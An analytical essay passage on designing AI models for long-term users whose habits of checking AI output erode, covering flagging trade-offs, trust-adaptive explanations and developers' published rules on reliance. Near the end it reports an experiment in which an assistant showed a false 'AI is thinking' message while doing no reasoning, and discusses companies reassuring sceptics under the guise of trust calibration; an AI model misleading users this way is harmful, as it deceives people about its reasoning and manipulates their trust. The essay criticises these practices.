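A developer can study present users by planting errors, counting how many people catch them and asking people what annoys them. Long-term users of a new assistant don't exist yet, so the developer has to predict their habits, and those predictions are uncertain. Even in colonoscopy, where researchers have looked directly for skill loss among doctors who use AI, the results are mixed.

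In the flagging example, B is certain to leave present users worse off by 0.5 per 100 uses at first. If their habits change as predicted, they later gain the same amount. If their habits don't change at all, the loss continues. Over a long period of later use, B is therefore worthwhile only if the prediction is at least slightly more likely than not to be right, because the later gains must also make up for the early losses.

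The assistant will probably also improve before the habits form. With the same catch rates, B helps long-term users only while the error rate is above about 3.3%. If the rate falls from 5% to 1%, A's total for long-term users is 0.9 and B's is 1.6. A developer that imposed flags on everyone would then have annoyed present users to prepare for a problem that a better model was about to reduce. This argument is weaker for tasks where errors remain common, or where users' relaxed habits lead them to attempt riskier tasks.

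Designing for long-term users can also be paternalistic. Someone who checks every reference may reasonably object to an assistant that slows them down because they might stop checking in three years. They can also change their habits, ask for more warnings or switch to another assistant. This objection is strongest when only the user would be harmed by a mistake. It is weaker for the leaflet with an invented reference, because the patients who read it didn't choose how carefully its author would check.

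### The case for long-term users

Some changes in users' habits are predictable enough to plan for. Chat users tended to settle on their wording within a few sessions, and people testing approval prompts refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A developer can often see within days how habits are changing, though it can't tell from this what people will do after five years.

The share of long-term users also rises as a product's growth slows. Suppose users relax after a year and nobody leaves. If the number of users doubles every year, half have been there for less than a year, so A and B cause equal harm on average if everyone uses the assistant equally often. If growth slows to 25% a year, only a fifth are that new, and A's average harm is 4.0 per 100 uses while B's is 3.7. A developer that chose A during rapid growth would then have the more harmful behavior, even though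 it hadn't changed anything.

The developer could switch to B at that point, but that may be too late. In the table of habits, people who were used to A did worse when flags appeared than they would have without them. They might eventually learn to read the flags, but some habits are harder to reverse. People who relied on GPT-4o for company were distressed when OpenAI withdrew it, and an accountant who has forgotten how to prepare a return may need months of practice. When a later correction would be this hard on users, a developer has a good reason to act on an uncertain prediction. If a software update can undo the effect, the developer can wait for better evidence.

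A company can design for long-term users without imposing its view of a good life on everyone. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible, optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply. They model it on a mentor or therapist who earns trust by being willing to tell people what they don't want to hear. The provider would have to decide over what period to measure well-being, whose interests to include and what role the assistant should play.

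Making the mode optional answers much of the objection about paternalism. But the people who choose it may be those who already worry about relying on the assistant, while those who have stopped checking its work without realizing it keep the standard mode. A provider could reduce this problem by asking everyone to choose at the start, before the assistant has much influence on their choice.

### Adapting to each user

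An assistant could instead give plain answers to people who check and flags to people who don't. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a version of this in the experiments described earlier, where people repeatedly rated their trust in a simulated AI. They tested the doctors and also laypeople answering school science questions, with 30 people in each group. When someone's trust was 4 or lower out of 10, the assistant added a few sentences supporting its advice. When trust was 9 or 10, it added one or two reasons its advice might be wrong.

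The researchers looked at cases where the person had at first disagreed with the AI. When trust was low, the supporting explanations made people reject correct advice 13–31% less often and improved their final accuracy by 10–19%. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt made people accept wrong advice 10–23% less often and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced mistakes when trust was high.

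Showing doctors supporting explanations every time made them less accurate, and showing them reasons for doubt every time helped less than doing so occasionally. The researchers suspect that people read the reasons for doubt less closely when they always see them, which is what we would expect from habituation, but the researchers didn't measure attention directly.

In another experiment, people answered the science questions with help from a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When their trust was very low or very high, their accuracy was 67.8% if the assistant adapted and 58.4% if it didn't.

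These comparisons probably overstate the benefit. An explanation can change a person's trust and therefore which later moments count as low or high trust, which partly undoes the random assignment. The gains from giving reasons for doubt were smaller when measured across all disagreements. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which chat users seldom do, and each took part in only one session. The experiments support adapting to a person's trust from moment to moment, but they don't show that an assistant can protect someone whose habits change over years.

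Outside an experiment, the assistant also has to estimate how much each person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods based on the record of earlier problems, such as how often the AI had been right. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with people's own ratings. No method scored above 0.5 out of 1 at detecting low or high trust. A score of 0.5 could mean that half of the moments a method flagged as low or high trust were wrong and that it missed half of the real ones.

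How accurately an assistant needs to tell present users from long-term users depends on the mix of users. If 20% of uses in the flagging example come from long-term users, giving everyone plain answers causes 2.5 units of harm per 100 uses. Perfect adaptation reduces this to 2.4, and each percentage point of uses that the assistant misjudges adds 0.005. Adapting therefore reduces harm only if the assistant judges more than 80% of uses correctly, and treating everyone as a present user is already right 80% of the time. If half of the uses come from long-term users, the assistant only has to judge more than 50% correctly.

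Even this assumes that the flags begin while people are still willing to learn to read them. An assistant that waits until a user has stopped checking may get the worse result for people used to A. How long someone has used an assistant is easy to measure, but newcomers may be less careful than experienced users. Whether people open sources or correct mistakes would be a better guide to how careful they are, though it would mean monitoring them more closely.

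That monitoring could also help a company manipulate people. Two doctors could ask about the same patient and get opposite kinds of explanation because one trusts the AI more. A company that earns money when people use its AI has a reason to reassure skeptical customers but much less reason to make trusting ones doubt. It could claim to be calibrating trust while only reassuring the skeptics.

Srinivasan and Thomason warn against misrepresenting what the AI believes and recommend telling users that the assistant is modeling their trust. Such a system could still easily mislead people. In one of their own experiments, when trust was low, the assistant displayed a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no additional reasoning. The message didn't help. A forced pause before a decision is more defensible because it doesn't require telling the user anything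 false. Flags based on how doubtful a claim is would also be easier to defend than reasons chosen to raise or lower someone's trust. The assistant could make the flags more or less prominent while giving everyone the same information.

### What developers' written rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow them.

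OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec in October 2025. Under this section, the assistant should avoid saying or doing things that might isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on it, even if they see it as a companion. OpenAI made the section a root-level rule, so neither users nor outside developers can override it.

Many other instructions are easier to change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) places as many as possible in a category called guidelines, to give users more control and avoid paternalism. Users can override a guideline without asking, because the assistant may infer what they want from context or from their history. For example, it can leave out basic explanations for an expert. But a user who habitually skips explanations could either understand them already or have stopped reading. If the assistant explains less in both cases, it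 gives less help to users who have stopped reading, who may need more.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude not to encourage excessive reliance on itself if this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about them having other support too. *Living constitutions* (November 2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on judgment with the short, rigid rules in Anthropic's 2023 version.

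Anthropic's approach covers practical as well as emotional reliance and gives a clearer role to what a person would want on reflection. But Claude has to infer this, often from a single conversation, which leaves more room for error. OpenAI's rule on emotional reliance is more predictable but allows fewer exceptions. It should apply to both a lonely user and one with many friends, even though the same affectionate reply may affect them differently.

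Both companies consider effects beyond the current reply. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing, and they warn against technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. But their guidance on reliance doesn't explain how Claude should respond as a person's habits change over several years. OpenAI's summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 updates cover topics such as teenagers, unsupported premises and the assistant's capabilities and limits, but they don't mention a rule for this either.

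Long use of an assistant can change what a person endorses on reflection, so appealing to reflection doesn't settle which preferences to design for. An accountant who is new to an assistant may want to keep the ability to prepare a return alone. Three years later, she may sincerely no longer care about keeping it. Holding her to the earlier wish could be paternalistic, but following her new preference could reward the assistant for having weakened that wish.

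An assistant could record the accountant's wishes at the start and ask again every January, showing the earlier answer and how well the accountant did on a recent return prepared without help. The accountant could still decide to let the skill go, but would know how much of it they had already lost.
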